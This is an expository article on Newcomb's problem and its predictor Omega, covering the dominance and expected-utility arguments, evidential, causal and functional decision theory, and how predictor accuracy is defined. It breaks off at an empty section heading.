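# Omega, the simulating predictor in Newcomb's problem

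## Newcomb's problem and the predictor called Omega

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The agent may take one box or two, and the contents of one box depend on what a very reliable predictor expected the agent to do. Many writers call this predictor Omega, after a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Decision theorists have disagreed about the problem for more than fifty years because two rules of good choice that agree in most everyday cases give opposite answers to it.

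### The game

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, write M for the million and K for the thousand.

The predictor first forms a belief about which option the agent will take. If it expects one-boxing, it puts M in the opaque box; if it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty. The agent chooses only after the predictor has gone away, and nobody touches the boxes in between. The agent knows all of this, and knows that the predictor has an excellent record.

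| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

To close a loophole, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose by a coin toss or another chance event. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* adds that Omega never plays the same person twice, so nobody can one-box to build a reputation for later games.

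### Two arguments

When Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), handed his *Scientific American* column over to the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick, Nozick set out the case for each choice in a few lines. The case for two-boxing is the dominance argument:

1. The predictor has already acted. The opaque box holds M or it holds nothing, and no choice made now can alter that.
2. If it holds M, taking both boxes brings M + K and taking one brings M.
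3. If it is empty, taking both boxes brings K and taking one brings nothing.
4. When one option pays more in every possible state of the world, and the choice has no influence on which state obtains, one should take that option.

So the agent should take both boxes and be K richer either way. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates the first premise with an opaque box that has no back, so a friend of the agent can see inside but cannot signal. Whatever the friend sees, if they care only about the agent's bank balance, they will hope the agent takes both boxes.

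The expected-utility argument leads the other way:

1. The predictor is almost always right, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike.
2. An agent who takes only the opaque box has therefore almost certainly met a predictor who expected this, and almost certainly gets M.
3. An agent who takes both boxes has almost certainly met a predictor who expected that, and almost certainly gets only K.
4. One should take the option with the highest expected payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability given that one takes that option.

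Schmidtz and Wright calculate the expected value of each choice for a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time. One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. The gap is so wide that one-boxing would still have the higher expected value if the predictor were only slightly better than a coin toss.

Each argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, and the dominance premise leads to bad conclusions without its clause about influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He has forgotten that studying changes his chance of passing.

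Dominance disappears if the payoff table sorts the states of the world by whether the predictor is right or wrong, instead of by what it predicted. One-boxing then pays M if the predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong; two-boxing pays K if the predictor is right and M + K if it is wrong. The four payoffs are the same as before, but neither option is better in both columns. Many readers who wrote to Gardner thought that this refuted the dominance argument. They held that dominance applies only when the probability of each state is the same whichever act one chooses, and the probability that the million is in the box plainly differs between the two acts.

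Nozick had stated that position in the 1969 essay that introduced the problem to philosophers, and had then rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency toward scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father, and so that he will die young. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for this reason. The man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was but has no influence on it. If a probabilistic link without any influence is no reason to play baseball, it is hard to see why it should be a reason to give up K.

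The parallel is good evidence against the expected-utility argument as it stands, though Nozick did not think it settled the matter. He wrote that someone who argues from a clear case to an unclear one must also explain why the unclear case is unclear. In the 1969 essay he favored taking both boxes, with evident unease, and asked one-boxers to explain how the predictor differs from the gene. Much of the later work on Omega is an attempt to answer that challenge.

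### Evidential and causal decision theory

The fourth premises of the two arguments have grown into two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome if one performed it. Learning that you had one-boxed would be better news than learning that you had two-boxed, because it would mean that you are very probably a millionaire. EDT therefore supports one-boxing and the expected-utility argument. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Since the act cannot cause the prediction, CDT supports two-boxing and the dominance argument.

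It would be a mistake to think that only EDT has a use for expected utility. Both theories score an act by the same sum: for each state of the world, take the probability of that state if one performs the act, multiply it by the value of the result, and add up. They disagree about the word "if". In EDT it stands for ordinary conditional probability, how likely the state is given the information that one performed the act. For CDT the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed another reading in a letter of 1972, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978. They used the probability that the state would obtain were one to perform the act. In Newcomb's problem this probability is the same for both acts, because neither act has any effect on the prediction. Let p be the agent's probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. Then

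value of one-boxing = pM

value of two-boxing = p(M + K) + (1 − p)K = pM + K

and two-boxing wins by exactly K, whatever p may be. Gibbard and Harper kept separate names for the two scores, "value" for how welcome the news of an act would be and "utility" for how well the act brings about what one wants.

People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters that reached *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. Another five proposed some form of cheating, 13 called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor could exist. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey cited in *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 39.0 percent chose two boxes and 31.2 percent chose one.

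One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so rational, they are not rich. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist whom Yudkowsky quotes in the 2008 post, answers through a character named Rachel, who took the sure thousand and got nothing more. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who refuses the thousand. But the predictor had already predicted that she would take it, so the million was never among her options, and taking the thousand was right given the options she had. Causal decision theorists also agree, without inconsistency, that anyone who could bind herself to one-box before the prediction should do so, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box. They deny that an unbound agent has any reason to one-box once the predictor has gone.

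Joyce's answer is consistent and explains why two-boxers end up with less money. Whether it also excuses them depends partly on what the predictor rewards, and versions of the story differ on that.

### From Nozick's Being to Omega

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 and discussed it at length with Nozick and others, but never published it. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would take only the opaque box: "why fight a God-like being?"

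Nozick called the predictor "the Being" and gave no figure for its accuracy, saying only that the agent has enormous confidence in its predictions. In Gardner's column, he suggested picturing a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of terrestrial psychology and measures the state of people's brains before predicting their choices. He added in parentheses that the predictor could also be God. Later retellings added other candidates. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) offers the reader a choice of a genie, a superior intelligence from another planet, a supercomputer that can scan minds, or God.

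Yudkowsky's Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that comes to Earth, selects a human being, sets down the two boxes and leaves for its next game. Omega has been right on each of 100 observed occasions: everyone who took both boxes found the opaque one empty, and everyone who took only the opaque box found a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper instead has a "Predictor" with a perfect record over a thousand games, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) has one who is right 99 percent of the time. Omega is now a stock character, which the wiki of the web forum LessWrong describes as sometimes perfect and sometimes almost perfect. The wiki compares it to Laplace's demon, the imaginary intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world.

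Calling the predictor Omega implies three things about it. Omega is reliable, and the agent knows it. Omega is also honest, meaning that it has filled the box or left it empty according to the announced rule. Otherwise the agent would have to consider Omega's motives as well as its prediction, and its good record would be little use to her. (The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's version only "claims" to have followed the rule, so the reader has to assume it is honest.) Finally, Omega has no stake in the result. An opponent in a game might gain from the agent's loss, but Omega does not, and it has left before she chooses.

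Omega also does not care how the agent reasons, and Yudkowsky uses this to answer the charge that the game rewards irrational people. He imagines a being that pays people for having a certain gene, or for listing their options in English and picking the last one in alphabetical order. Such a being would be rewarding a method, whereas Omega pays anyone it expects to one-box, for good reasons, bad reasons or none. This is a fair reply to a two-boxer who complains that Omega penalises her theory as such. It does not by itself refute Rachel, who can say that by the time she chose, the prediction about her was as far beyond her control as a gene would have been.

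The name Omega doesn't specify how the predictor works. A record of 100 correct predictions in 100 games is evidence that Omega predicts well, but it could have achieved that record by measuring brains, working through each person's reasoning or being very good at judging types of people. Some of Gardner's correspondents noticed that the method might matter. They said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor was going to make its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take both if the forecast came earlier, because their deliberations could not then have affected it. Schmidtz and Wright based their answer on a similar point. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal effect on the opaque box, but would have reason to take only one if they could not rule out some influence.

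### A calculator and its double

Asking how a prediction relates to a choice requires separating the several things that "choice" can mean. A pocket calculator is a good place to start. When someone types in 6288 + 1048, the screen shows 7336.

The calculator's algorithm is its procedure for addition, which works for any pair of numbers. Given these two numbers, the procedure has one correct result, 7336, which is the output. The digits on the screen are a physical event, and they can differ from the output if the machine is faulty. A LessWrong discussion, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, gives the example of three error-prone calculators, two showing 17 and one showing 18. An observer would conclude that the true answer is probably 17 and that one display is wrong.

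Suppose someone on the other side of the world wants to know what the first calculator will show. She types the same sum into a second calculator, reads 7336, and concludes that the first will show that too, although she has never seen its screen. The second calculator may have a quite different design, as long as it does the same sum correctly.

| | With the calculators | In Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
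| Algorithm | The procedure for adding | The procedure that turns the agent's situation into a choice |
| Output | 7336 | "One box" or "two boxes" |
| Physical act | The digits on the first screen | The agent's hand reaching for the boxes |
| Predictor's belief | What the distant observer expects the first screen to show | What Omega expects the agent to do |

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the LessWrong writer Wei Dai describes an artificial agent's decision in much the same terms: source code S, a string X that holds its memories and sensory data, and an output string Y. This description fits a human less closely. The essay *Notes on "Can you control the past"* describes a person as something larger that contains the algorithm, and Omega examined the algorithm, not the person now standing before the boxes.

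Yudkowsky's 2010 paper places one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. You have inspected both machines down to the last transistor, but you have not done the multiplication and know only that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. You might gladly pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669186, and another $1 for one that wins $10 if the screen on Neptune shows 669168. But you would not pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen. These bets would make no sense with two separate dice, because once you know everything about their state, you can learn nothing more about one from how the other falls. They make sense with the calculators because you are uncertain about the same piece of arithmetic in both places.

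An observer can also predict what a calculator will show without doing the sum. A shopkeeper who knows that his customers' bills usually come to less than ten thousand can predict that the next one will too, and he will usually be right. But he bases his prediction on past totals, so if the next bill came to twelve thousand, he would still predict less than ten thousand and be wrong, while a second calculator given the same sum would show twelve thousand.

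Yudkowsky and Soares think that a difference of this kind answers Nozick's challenge. A gene does not work out what its carrier will decide, but a predictor may have a model of the agent that goes through the agent's own reasoning, and they built functional decision theory around that possibility. Newcomb's problem does not specify which sort of predictor Omega is. The agent learns Omega's record of successes and its rule for filling a box, but she has to ask whether Omega's belief depends on the output of her algorithm or on something about her that usually goes along with it.

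## What it means to say that the predictor is accurate

The agent knows Omega mostly by its record, and "right 99 percent of the time" can describe that record in three ways. It can mean that 99 percent of all Omega's predictions were correct. It can mean that Omega predicted correctly for 99 percent of the people who took one box and 99 percent of those who took both. Or it can mean that 99 percent of the people Omega expected to take one box did so, as did 99 percent of those it expected to take both.

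Suppose that 99 of 100 players take both boxes, and that a predictor says "two boxes" every time without looking at anyone. It is right 99 percent of the time overall, but it is never right about one-boxers, so anyone who takes one box finds it empty. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's recollection of a similar predictor. On first hearing the problem, he thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could forecast that for everyone and be about 90 percent accurate. He later acknowledged that he was wrong about what people would choose. Slate has the opposite case, in which Gardner's correspondents preferred one box by about five to two. A predictor that always said "one box" would have been right about more than 70 percent of them. It would also have filled every box, so anyone who took both would have collected $1,001,000.

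Neal, a statistician, also gives an example of a predictor with some real skill. Four-fifths of the players belong to a group in which 5 percent one-box, and the other fifth belong to a group in which 55 percent do. The predictor says "two boxes" for everyone in the large group and "one box" for everyone in the small one. For every 100 players this gives:

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box | Total |
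|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Took both boxes | 9 | 76 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The predictor is right about 11 + 76 = 87 of the 100 players, so its overall accuracy is 87 percent. The rows give the chance of a correct prediction given the player's choice, which is 73.3 percent for one-boxers (11 of 15) and 89.4 percent for two-boxers (76 of 85). The columns give the chance that a player makes the predicted choice, which is 55 percent when the predictor expects one-boxing (11 of 20) and 95 percent when it expects two-boxing (76 of 80).

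An agent deciding what to do needs the rows, which give the chance of the million if she takes one box and if she takes both. The columns would help someone who had seen the prediction and wanted to bet on the choice, but they can be very misleading about the boxes. Suppose a predictor is right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers, and only 10 of 1,000 players are one-boxers. The predictor fills the box for 9 of the 10 one-boxers and, by mistake, for 99 of the 990 two-boxers. Of the 108 people who find a million dollars, 99 took both boxes. Someone who interviewed only these millionaires would conclude that two-boxing makes people rich, although a one-boxer had a 90 percent chance of the million and a two-boxer had a 10 percent chance.

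### Levi's objection

Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, argued that the usual story leaves the answer undetermined. As Neal summarises the argument, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the overall share of correct predictions is close to 1. If far more people make one choice than the other, this leaves open how often the predictor is right about each kind of player. Suppose 99 of 100 players two-box. The lazy predictor, who predicts two-boxing for everyone, is right 99 percent of the time overall, and so is a skilled predictor who is right about 99 percent of each kind of player. Against the lazy predictor, EDT recommends taking both boxes, since a one-boxer gets nothing. Against the skilled one, it recommends taking one box, for an expected $990,000 rather than $11,000. An agent who knows only the 99 percent figure can't tell which predictor she is facing.

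The original text gives some support to Levi's reading. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) says the story should lead you to believe that the being's prediction about your choice will almost certainly be correct. A person who is nearly sure that she will two-box could believe this without having any confidence in the being's predictions about one-boxers.

Neal replies that it is natural to require the same accuracy, R, for one-boxers and two-boxers, because R then measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people make each choice. This is surely what Nozick meant, since in Gardner's column he says separately that the Being will almost certainly have predicted your choice if you take both boxes and if you take only the second. Schmidtz and Wright likewise describe a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time and use 0.9 as its accuracy for each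 choice.

So Levi found a gap in the wording that one extra sentence in the story can close. An agent who actually met such a predictor would have more trouble, because she would have to learn R from the record. A hundred correct predictions out of a hundred are good evidence about both choices only if a fair number of people made each one. If 98 of those players had taken both boxes, she would have only two cases of one-boxing to go on.

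### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let R₁ be the chance that the prediction is correct if the agent one-boxes, and R₂ the chance that it is correct if she two-boxes. EDT then values the two acts as follows:

value of one-boxing = R₁M

value of two-boxing = (1 − R₂)(M + K) + R₂K = (1 − R₂)M + K

One-boxing has the higher value when R₁M is greater than (1 − R₂)M + K. Dividing by M and rearranging gives

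R₁ + R₂ − 1 > K/M

The left side, R₁ + R₂ − 1, is the extra chance of a million that goes with one-boxing, since a one-boxer finds the million with probability R₁ and a two-boxer finds it with probability 1 − R₂. Under EDT, one-boxing is better when that extra chance is worth more than a guaranteed K. With the usual sums, K/M is 0.001, so one-boxing breaks even when the extra chance is a tenth of a percentage point.

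If the predictor is equally good at both kinds of player, R₁ = R₂ = R, and the condition becomes

R > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005

At R = 0.5005, one-boxing and two-boxing are each worth $500,500. At R = 0.9, the formulas give $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, as Schmidtz and Wright calculated. CDT has no such threshold because it uses the same probability of a full box for both acts, so R doesn't affect the comparison.

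The version for unequal accuracies also covers predictors who always make the same prediction. Always predicting two boxes gives R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 1, and always predicting one box gives the reverse. In both cases R₁ + R₂ − 1 is zero, so EDT takes both boxes, however high the overall share of correct predictions is. For the predictor in Neal's table, R₁ + R₂ − 1 is about 0.63, far above the threshold of 0.001. A predictor can even be bad at spotting one-boxers and still exceed the threshold. If R₁ is 0.2 and R₂ is 0.9, four in five one-boxers leave with nothing, but one-boxing has an expected payoff of $200,000 and two-boxing only $101,000.

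Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out the figure of 0.5005 and saw no further puzzle. Nozick pointed out that they were either maximising money or valuing every extra dollar equally, and that the cutoff would otherwise be different. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers merely value money differently. But as Nozick answered, two people can make the same choices among ordinary gambles for money and still disagree about the boxes. Neal removes the complication by adjusting the sums until the differences in value to the agent have the intended ratio. The exact ratio matters little, since the threshold is only 0.55 even if M is just ten times K.

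For a fixed R, EDT recommends taking one box as long as K is below (2R − 1)M, which is $980,000 for a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time. According to Slate, Nozick observed in the 1990s that even resolute two-boxers will take one box if the transparent box holds only $1, and that all but the most diehard one-boxers will take both if it holds $900,000. He inferred that nobody is completely confident in either argument. Someone who followed EDT strictly with that predictor would still take one box and give up the $900,000, because it is below the $980,000 threshold.

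In his 1969 essay, Nozick presumed that "each of us" would take both boxes if the predictor were right with a probability of only 0.6. EDT still recommends one-boxing at that accuracy, since one-boxing would be worth an expected $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about how people would behave, and notes that philosophers often discuss the problem with a predictor who is only 90 percent reliable. In a related experiment in 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They said that 92 percent of those who took only the opaque box had found 250 points in it, against 17 percent of those who took both. The sure prize was 20 points. That makes R₁ 0.92 and R₂ 0.83, so the extra chance of the large prize is 0.75, and EDT recommends one-boxing if it is above 0.08. Sixty-five percent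 of the participants took one box. This does not show who is right about Nozick's case, because the program did not exist, the stakes were around a dollar, and the claimed accuracy was much higher than 0.6. If Nozick is right, many one-boxers are not following EDT. Someone who one-boxes at 0.99 and two-boxes at 0.6 has given up an expected $199,000 in the second case, and must have some other reason for treating a near-certain predictor differently.

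### Whether the record applies to you

William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of people who choose one box and people who choose two, when they should compare what a given individual would get from each choice. A causal decision theorist will agree. The objection also raises a difficulty for EDT on its own terms, because the predictor's success rate among other people may not be the right probability to use in your own case.

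Neal deals with this by stating two conditions. The public one is that an outside observer, going by past results, would find the predictor right with probability R about one-boxers and about two-boxers. The personal one concerns the agent's own probabilities. Let B stand for everything she knows while she is making up her mind. Then

P(correct | she one-boxes, and B) = P(correct | she two-boxes, and B) = R

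The agent's background knowledge, B, may include the facts that she lives in Paris, has a headache, hated her course on decision theory and is leaning toward one box. But nothing in B must change how accurate she takes the predictor to be, once she supposes that she has made a particular choice. EDT needs a condition like this because it uses probabilities conditional on everything the agent knows, whereas the published success rate is conditional only on the choice.

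A story that Neal takes from a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger shows how the personal condition can fail. The predictor on a game show is an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time. The first contestant, a working parent of three, takes one box while a group of philosophy students scoff at her, and she wins the million. Their classmate plays next. Cassandra has asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and leaves with $1,000. Neal points out that this student can work out that the box is empty before she chooses, because she knows what Cassandra asked and has just heard what philosophy students think of one-boxing. She is in effectively the same position as someone who can see into the boxes, and advocates of both EDT and CDT generally agree that such a person should take both.

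The inequality in the previous section leads to the same conclusion. Suppose you know which category the predictor has put you in, and that it predicts one-boxing for people in that category with probability p. Then the chance that your box is full is p whatever you do. For you, R₁ is p and R₂ is 1 − p, so R₁ + R₂ − 1 is zero, even if the predictor's public accuracy is 99 percent.

Neal tries to repair the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who is new to philosophy and has never heard what her classmates think. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is now evidence of how such students choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she might decide that her background makes her atypical. Cassandra could be right about 99 percent of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting the few who were intelligence officers.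 A very high R makes such an exception less plausible. If a predictor is right 90 percent of the time, you can easily suspect that you belong to an unusual tenth of humanity, but at 99.99 percent you would have to belong to a much smaller minority.

Neal calculates how much private knowledge changes your probability that the prediction is correct, using several cases in which a predictor with R = 0.7 sorts people into two categories. If you don't know your own category, the probability stays at exactly 0.7. If you know it but have no idea how common one-boxing is in either category, the probability is 0.717 if your category holds 80 percent of people and 0.631 if it holds 20 percent. In one of his more lopsided cases, you are in the smaller category and began by suspecting that most people in both categories two-box. The prediction is then correct with probability 0.769 if you one-box and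 0.287 if you two-box.

That last case clearly violates the personal condition. But R₁ + R₂ − 1 is still 0.056, and EDT still recommends taking one box, with an expected payoff of $769,000 against $714,000 for taking both. So the condition is stricter than it needs to be to make EDT and CDT disagree. With a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, knowledge about yourself changes what EDT recommends only when it removes almost all of the connection between your choice and the prediction, as it does for the philosophy student.

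The Slate writer says he would take both boxes against a human predictor who relied on statistics about women, left-handers, Ph.D.s and Republicans. EDT would support that choice if he already knew how people like him tend to choose. If he didn't, his choice would still be evidence about what the statistics show, and he would need a causal argument for taking both boxes.

Nozick's original story gives you better evidence than most retellings do. The being in it has often correctly predicted your own choices and those of other people, "many of whom are similar to you". Yudkowsky's Omega has a record of 100 games against other people, so you have to judge how closely they resemble you.

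### Two probability networks

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford think the discussion of accuracy is beside the point. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), they argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are describing two different games, and that the usual story leaves unspecified which one is being played. They represent each game by a Bayes net, a diagram of uncertain quantities connected by arrows, in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities whose arrows lead into it. The quantities here are the player's choice and the predictor's forecast.

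A character called Fearful draws the arrow from the choice to the forecast. The predictor fixes how likely each forecast is given each choice, which amounts to fixing its accuracy, and the player fixes only how likely she is to make each choice. If q is her probability of taking both boxes, and the predictor is equally accurate about either choice, her expected payoff is

(1 − q)RM + q[(1 − R)M + K]

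When R is above 0.5005, she does best with q = 0 and takes one box. Realist, the other character, holds that the player can choose without regard to the forecast. The predictor fixes only the probability p that it forecasts one-boxing, and the expected payoff is

(1 − q)pM + q(pM + K) = pM + qK

This is highest at q = 1, whatever p is, so Realist takes both boxes. A longer version of the paper, also called *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, gives both sums in full and concludes that one can state the story in Fearful's terms or in Realist's, "but not both".

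They can't be combined because they require different values of R₁ + R₂ − 1. If the choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor must expect one-boxing just as often from people who two-box as from people who one-box, so R₁ equals 1 − R₂ and R₁ + R₂ − 1 is zero. But if the predictor is right more than half the time about both kinds of player, R₁ + R₂ − 1 must be greater than zero. For example, a player who takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast was makes perfect prediction of her choices impossible. The only exception is a player who is certain to choose one way, because then there is no second kind of player to compare. Wolpert and Benford call perfect accuracy a "red herring" because the same clash arises for every accuracy above one half. They also deny that the dominance and expected-utility principles conflict, since Fearful and Realist are each maximising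 expected payoff in their own game.

The mathematics is correct, but the application to the dispute is doubtful. Neal objects that Realist's network discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer can reject that network and believe that the forecast is very probably right, and that one-boxers are therefore much more likely to find the million. She can still hold that her act has no influence on what is in the box, which is all that CDT needs. Neal quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who insisted that a causal theory must weigh outcomes by the agent's probabilities for how things stand, without first conditioning them on the act. Nozick's would-be academic likewise thinks, without contradiction, that his career and his father's identity are correlated, but doesn't think that one affects the other.

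Wolpert and Benford see it as an advantage that they need no concept of causation. But without one, they have trouble representing what most two-boxers believe, which is that the choice and the forecast match because both depend on something about the agent that was already there when the predictor examined her. Their diagram has only two quantities, the choice and the forecast, so it leaves out this third factor.

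## Modelling the predictor's belief as an output of the agent's algorithm

The obvious candidate for this third factor is the agent's algorithm, at least if Omega predicts by running it. All of Newcomb's problem then fits into a short program. S stands for the algorithm, which takes a description of the problem and returns "one" or "two":

```
prediction = S("Newcomb's problem")      # Omega runs S

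if prediction == "one":   opaque_box = 1000000
else:                     opaque_box = 0

choice = S("Newcomb's problem")          # the agent runs S

if choice == "one":       payoff = opaque_box
else:                     payoff = opaque_box + 1000
```

Omega calls S first, and the agent calls it later, after Omega has left. No signal passes from the second call to the first. But S is a fixed procedure and both calls give it the same description, so both return the same answer, just as two working calculators do when given the same sum.

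To decide, the agent calculates the program's payoff for each answer that S could return. If S returns "one", Omega fills the box, the agent leaves the thousand behind, and the payoff is M. If S returns "two", Omega leaves the box empty, the agent takes both, and the payoff is K. The other two payoffs in the original table, M + K and nothing, are excluded because they would require the two calls to return different answers. One-boxing therefore pays M − K, or $999,000, more than two-boxing.

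A causal decision theorist can agree that Omega ran S and still reject this calculation. In her model, the prediction is unknown but already fixed when the agent chooses. She holds the first line constant, varies only the second call, and gets pM for one-boxing and pM + K for two-boxing, as before. The two sides can agree about everything that physically happens, but they disagree about which lines of the program would change together if the agent took one box.

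### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) put decisions in this form by asking what follows if the agent's algorithm S, given input X, returns Y instead of Z. Any program that calls S with X then receives Y, and Dai calls the resulting differences in that program's computation the computational consequences of Y. The logical consequences are a wider class that includes effects on programs that never call S. These programs may call different code that returns the same output as S, either always or only on some inputs. Omega therefore doesn't need an exact copy of the agent's algorithm and can use any equivalent procedure.

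Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. The agent estimates how the programs she cares about would run if she returned each possible output, and picks the output with the highest expected utility. People came to call this updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent doesn't begin by updating her probabilities on what she has seen. Her observations matter only as the input to S. Dai left two large problems open: how to form sensible beliefs about mathematical facts that one has not worked out, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

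Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory (TDT) in a follow-up, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A TDT agent chooses as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she implements, wherever else it runs. Yudkowsky argues for this using causal graphs, whose arrows run from causes to effects. Normally, if you know everything that feeds into two separate events, you learn nothing more about one by seeing the other. But if two calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune do the same multiplication, seeing one screen lets you predict the other. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph is missing something the screens share, and adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen.

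In Newcomb's problem, the extra node is the output of the agent's algorithm. One arrow runs from it to the prediction and another to the act. A TDT agent compares her options by setting this node to "one", then to "two", and following both arrows each time. Yudkowsky admitted he had no complete method for drawing such graphs. The gaps included computations that are only loosely correlated, and computations that reason about another computation without running it. The second gap matters a great deal here, since a predictor may well work out what an agent will do without running a copy of her.

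In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had already written out its rule beside that of CDT:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E stands for expected value, V for the value of the outcome, x for what the agent has observed, P for her probabilities and G for her graph. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one node of the graph to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest unchanged. In the CDT rule, the agent applies it to her physical act, while in the FDT rule she applies it to the output of the procedure she is running.

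| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sets | Her physical act | The output of her algorithm |
| What changes as a result | The payoff | The act, the prediction, the contents of the box and the payoff |
| Value of one-boxing, predictor right 99 percent of the time | pM | 0.99M = $990,000 |
| Value of two-boxing | pM + K | 0.01M + K = $11,000 |

The FDT rule refers to itself, because the agent's model must contain a variable for the output of the function she is using to decide. She can name this variable without knowing its value, so the self-reference need not be circular. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

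Another worry is that an FDT agent who understands all this seems to have reason to take the extra thousand, since she is nearly certain that she will one-box and so 99 percent certain that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that her confidence depends on what her algorithm returns. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that the algorithm returns "two", in which case the box is probably empty.

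### Algorithmic dependence

In these theories the prediction depends on the algorithm's output, although the act does not cause the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and use three more calculator examples to distinguish it from causation and mere correlation. In the first, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. Her note depends on the output and is also caused by it, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second, two species that have never met build calculators on opposite sides of the universe, and both calculators do the same sum. Their displays depend on the same arithmetic, with no shared history to explain the match. In the third, the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Their colours are not dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought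 a green one.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who rejects FDT, describes how it differs from CDT in much the same way in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent reasons like a CDT agent, except that she also takes into account the correlations that would change if her algorithm's output were different.

The size of the dependence can be written as a number, s: the probability that Omega predicts one-boxing if the algorithm returns "one", minus the probability that it predicts one-boxing if the algorithm returns "two". One-boxing then beats two-boxing by

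sM − K

In the two-call program s is 1, and in the causal model it is 0. For Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor, s is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which gives a margin of $979,000. The break-even value of s is K/M, or 0.001, which is also the break-even value of R₁ + R₂ − 1 under EDT. But R₁ and R₂ measure how often predictions match choices for any reason, while s counts only the part of that match that would change with the algorithm's output.

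The two measures differ in the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, which develops in 99 percent of people with the lesion and 1 percent of everyone else. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so under EDT in its simplest form she should refrain. But the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, and whether she has it does not depend on what her algorithm returns. So s is 0, and she should smoke under FDT, as she should under CDT.

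Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test that a causal decision theorist should accept. She is offered two binding commitments: one to take only one box, starting before Omega makes its prediction, and one to refrain from smoking, starting before the cancer spreads. Causal decision theorists already accept that she should make the first. She will turn down the second because it does nothing for her health. The two problems therefore differ in a way that matters even by her standards, which is a good answer to Nozick's request for a difference between the predictor and the gene. But the test doesn't show that an agent who never made the commitment should act as if she had.

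### Looking inside the predictor

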